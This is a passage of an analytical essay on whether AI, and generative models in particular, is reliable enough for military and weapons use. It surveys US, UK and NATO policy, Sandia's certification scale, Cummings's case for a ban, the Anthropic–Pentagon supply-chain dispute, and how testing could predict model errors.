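Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, by contrast, calls for an "AI-first" force and aims to give personnel the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Thirty days is enough time to rerun old questions with known answers and compute a new threshold, but probably not to collect recent cases from a war and find out which answers were right.

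The Pentagon has stricter rules for code. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 classifies AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. An intelligence agency could apply the same rules to factual claims. An officer reading a report would then know which sentences came from a model, and would know not to treat them as established until a person had checked them.

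Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September that covers all counter-drone systems, whether or not they contain AI. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that approvers will issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Offices must reuse another service's test results for commanders who face the same threat. This saves time, but the weather, the background and the friendly aircraft nearby may differ from those in the tests. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the department issued a corrected copy of the memo on 10 November.

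### British and NATO policy

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), published in November 2024, sets out how British Ministry of Defence staff should make AI dependable. It implements five ethical principles from 2022. The reliability principle requires systems to perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters", and requires regular review and testing of those parameters, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new context. The principle addresses distribution shift more directly than most such principles do, but it doesn't define "acceptable".

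NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Its reliability principle is close to the American one and requires explicitly defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. Member states apply the principles through their own procedures, so two allies can both follow them and still accept different error rates.

### Attempts to make reliability measurable

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, runs a programme called AI Quantified that seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do across whole classes of problems, rather than scores on individual problems. A score of 95% on 1,000 photographs of vehicles measures accuracy only on those photographs, whereas a guarantee would specify in advance which vehicles, distances and weather the 95% applies to, and why. As a research programme, it places no duty on anyone who buys or uses a system.

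Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, propose a scale that a certifier could use. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, and their scale for robustness has five levels:

1. informal claims after a few tests;
2. documented tests of the expected conditions;
3. systematic tests that yield numerical limits on performance;
4. statistical guarantees, such as conformal prediction, together with monitoring in use;
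5. mathematical proofs that combine to guarantee how the whole system behaves.

The researchers say measures such as calibration error and the size of conformal sets could define a pass mark. They are trying the approach on an image model that detects drones. They use an ensemble of models to find where uncertainty is high, generate more synthetic images like those cases, then retrain and measure again. In preliminary results, the model was less likely to be right when its uncertainty was high.

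Darling and colleagues leave open how high the uncertainty should be before the system alerts someone or declines to decide, and whether that threshold should differ between military and civilian airspace. Their method also finds weaknesses only where the copies of the model in the ensemble disagree. If they all mistake a new type of drone for a bird, the uncertainty stays low and the researchers generate no new images of it.

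The table compares these texts with ICD 203, the standard for US intelligence analysis.

| Text | Calibrated uncertainty | Measurable test | Role of human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not mentioned | Requires tests but leaves the thresholds to officials | "Appropriate levels", without approval of each strike |
| ICD 203 | Likelihood terms with fixed probability ranges | None for a model's accuracy | The analyst makes the judgement |
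| UK principles behind JSP 936 | Not mentioned | "Acceptable" limits, reviewed regularly | Clear responsibility and means of control |
| NATO principles | Not mentioned | Tests within defined uses, without thresholds | Clear human responsibility |
| Sandia proposal (not binding) | Calibration error and conformal sets | Yes, with the pass marks still open | A person can take over when uncertainty is high |

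The only binding US text discussed here that ties words to probabilities was written for human analysts. It relies on their judgement to catch a model's errors, whereas the weapons directive also requires testing.

### The case for a ban

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Cummings argues that governments should bar generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. She considers it unfit for weapon systems even as an assistive tool, so a person's approval would not make it acceptable.

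Her argument starts from the kind of decision involved. Software already handles balanced flight and fixed rules well, which is why drones work. But some decisions have no rule. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. US officials called the sign a ruse and the plant a biological weapons facility, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Cummings argues that generative models can't reason reliably under this much uncertainty, and that their hallucinations add to it. Her evidence includes these results:

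| Task | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning without much human help | GPT-4 | Succeeded in about 12% of attempts |
| Planning a route | GPT-4 | Succeeded in 10.3%, or 14.7% with help visualising the grid |
| Diagnosing complex eye conditions | GPT-4 | 43.1–67.6% accuracy, far below trainees |
| Scientific writing | GPT-4 | 28.6% hallucination rate |
| Legal analysis | ChatGPT 4 | 58% hallucination rate |
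| OpenAI's own tests | Its latest models at the time | 33–79% hallucination rate |

Most of these figures come from GPT-4, which developers have since replaced several times, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model fails. The rates also depend heavily on the task. The 79% appears to come from o4-mini's guesses on the hard questions in SimpleQA. Summarising supplied documents is easier, though Cummings cites a study in which a system that could look up sources still hallucinated in 27.6% of news summaries.

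Better scores alone would not meet her condition, which is that researchers can predict hallucinations. A model that is wrong once in 500 answers would still fail it if nobody could predict which answers would be wrong.

She also draws on accident records for self-driving cars. In US federal data, the car failed to detect an object in about 10% of these crashes. In twice as many, it detected something that wasn't there, braked hard and was hit from behind. These cars use vision systems that are not necessarily generative, and shares of crashes aren't error rates per mile. But the comparison does show that a false detection can cause as much trouble as a missed one, and that developers with years of road data still can't predict when one will occur.

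Two claims in the paper are weaker. Cummings writes that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, even on the same input. In practice, setting a language model's temperature to zero removes most of that variation, though the model remains sensitive to wording at any setting. She also treats the Pentagon's insistence on a human in the loop as an admission that AI can't be trusted, but the Congressional Research Service reads the directive as containing no such requirement.

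### Supervision under time pressure

Cummings argues that human checking, the usual answer to worries about errors, fails for weapons because remote operators become overloaded and prone to automation bias when they receive a lot of false information and have little time.

The arithmetic supports her for fast engagements. If a defence system flags 30 objects a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, every minute of attack requires 300 seconds of checking, or five operators working without pause. A single operator would have to leave 24 of the 30 objects unchecked or spend only two seconds on each. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions even without the pressure of a missile attack.

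Cummings's argument is less convincing for slow decisions, because staff who plan a strike days ahead have time to look for a second source, and an overloaded operator is then a staffing problem. She suggests that AI might succeed in low-uncertainty cases such as striking a building on a sunny day, but good weather only makes the building easier to hit. With the baby milk factory and the school in Minab, the doubt was about what was inside. Extra time helps resolve that doubt only if the staff have other evidence to consult.

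### The case for using it now

Cummings states the main objection to her own proposal. Systems based on neural networks mature through use in the real world, and nobody knew how common phantom braking was until cars drove on public roads. If developers could test generative AI for weapons only in simulation, they would take far longer to find its hidden faults. She thinks such a system likely cannot mature through simulation alone.

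She sets two conditions, a well-funded national programme on hallucinations and a new science of testing that includes physical ranges for controlled tests in the real world. Such ranges would be very expensive. She points out that military drones were developed for 30 years before their first deployment, while generative AI reached the market in about six years with no military development.

An easier way to test a model under real conditions is to run it during live missions without letting it affect them. Penda Health did something similar when its tool graded visits in the background for clinicians who couldn't see the results. An armed force could record what the model would have identified or struck, and compare that with what people decided and what investigators later learned. This would expose the model's errors on real data before anyone relied on its output, but it would not show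 how operators react to its advice, and the truth about many targets would remain unknown.

The Pentagon argues that an opponent who fields autonomous systems first may win battles while the other side is still testing. Hegseth told an audience at Quantico on 30 September that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. He plans a new command for autonomous and robotic systems but does not expect to create it for another year.

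Delaying a weapon for more tests can do harm, sometimes enough to justify using it early. Suppose a base expects 100 hostile drones during six more months of tests. Without a new defence system, 20 get through, and with it only 8. If tests so far suggest that the system will also fire on one friendly aircraft in that time, a commander has to weigh 12 drone strikes against firing on that aircraft, and might reasonably choose to use the system now. If the real number of friendly aircraft is five, the commander might choose differently. Justifying early use therefore requires a trustworthy error rate as much as justifying delay does, and commanders can't get one if they skip the tests.

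### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A version of this dispute reached the courts in 2026. Anthropic and three other AI companies had won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the court's opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and the department began to remove it.

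The weapons clause was about reliability, whereas the surveillance clause was about rights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading model inside an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about permission for future use.

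The Pentagon also argued from reliability. Anthropic feared that a weapon would strike the wrong target, whereas Hegseth feared that a model would stop working during an operation because its maker had trained it to refuse. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems.

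On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

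The factual basis is thinner than that phrase suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, wrote that Congress meant the law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

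In August a federal judge in San Francisco had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. For now the designation under the supply-chain law stands.

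The appeals court asked whether Hegseth had acted within the law, and the San Francisco court found retaliation. Neither ruling establishes whether a language model is reliable enough for a weapon. Published accounts of the case include no measured error rates from either side, for wrong strikes or for refusals.

The ruling could still affect how developers treat uncertainty. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that it would discourage companies from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They were concerned with limits on use, but a model that abstains when it is unsure also fails to engage, and a company that has watched this case may hesitate to sell one. The Pentagon could remove that worry by writing the abstention threshold into the contract, so both sides know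 in advance when the model will decline.

Anthropic's restrictions are much narrower than the ban Cummings proposes. The company allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and press accounts describe it being used this way in the war with Iran. Cummings's ban would cover any generative AI that influences the direction of a weapon, so it would probably rule out some of that work.

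### Whether errors can be predicted

Both disputes would be easier to settle if anyone could predict which cases a model will get wrong, and not only how many. Suppose a system identifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 20 wrong. If 15 of the errors are among the 100 vehicles seen in fog, operators can check those 100 by hand, leaving 5 errors in the other 900, or about 0.6%. If the errors follow no pattern, checking any 100 vehicles removes about two errors, and the error rate among the rest stays at about 2%.

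An opponent makes the difference larger. If the opponent learns that the system makes more errors in fog and moves only in fog, the error rate climbs from 2% to 15%, and an army that had only counted errors would keep expecting 2%. An army that had predicted them would have a person judge every vehicle. It would avoid the wrong strikes but lose the system's help when it needed that help most, which is close to the failure Hegseth described. Predicting errors doesn't remove the conflict between the two fears, but it lets a commander decide knowingly which risk to accept.

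Semantic entropy and token probabilities can identify many wrong answers to short factual questions, so Cummings's claim that no reliable method can predict when a hallucination is likely is too strong for those questions. It holds up better in the conditions she has in mind, where an opponent can plant reports and the cases keep changing.

A test could narrow the disagreement. Before the trial, the developer would list the conditions in which the model is likely to fail and set the uncertainty score above which it abstains. Independent testers would run the model on a physical range against a team that plays the enemy and chooses its own decoys. If most errors occurred outside the listed conditions and at scores below the threshold, Cummings would be right about that model. If nearly all occurred within those conditions, the Pentagon would have a defensible case for using the model outside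 them. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, so the test would need no new law.

Testers would still need to see the system handle about 3,000 engagements alone without an error to show that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong, and they would have to consider repeating the trials for each new model. Few test ranges could do that every time a vendor releases a new version, and certainly not within 30 days.
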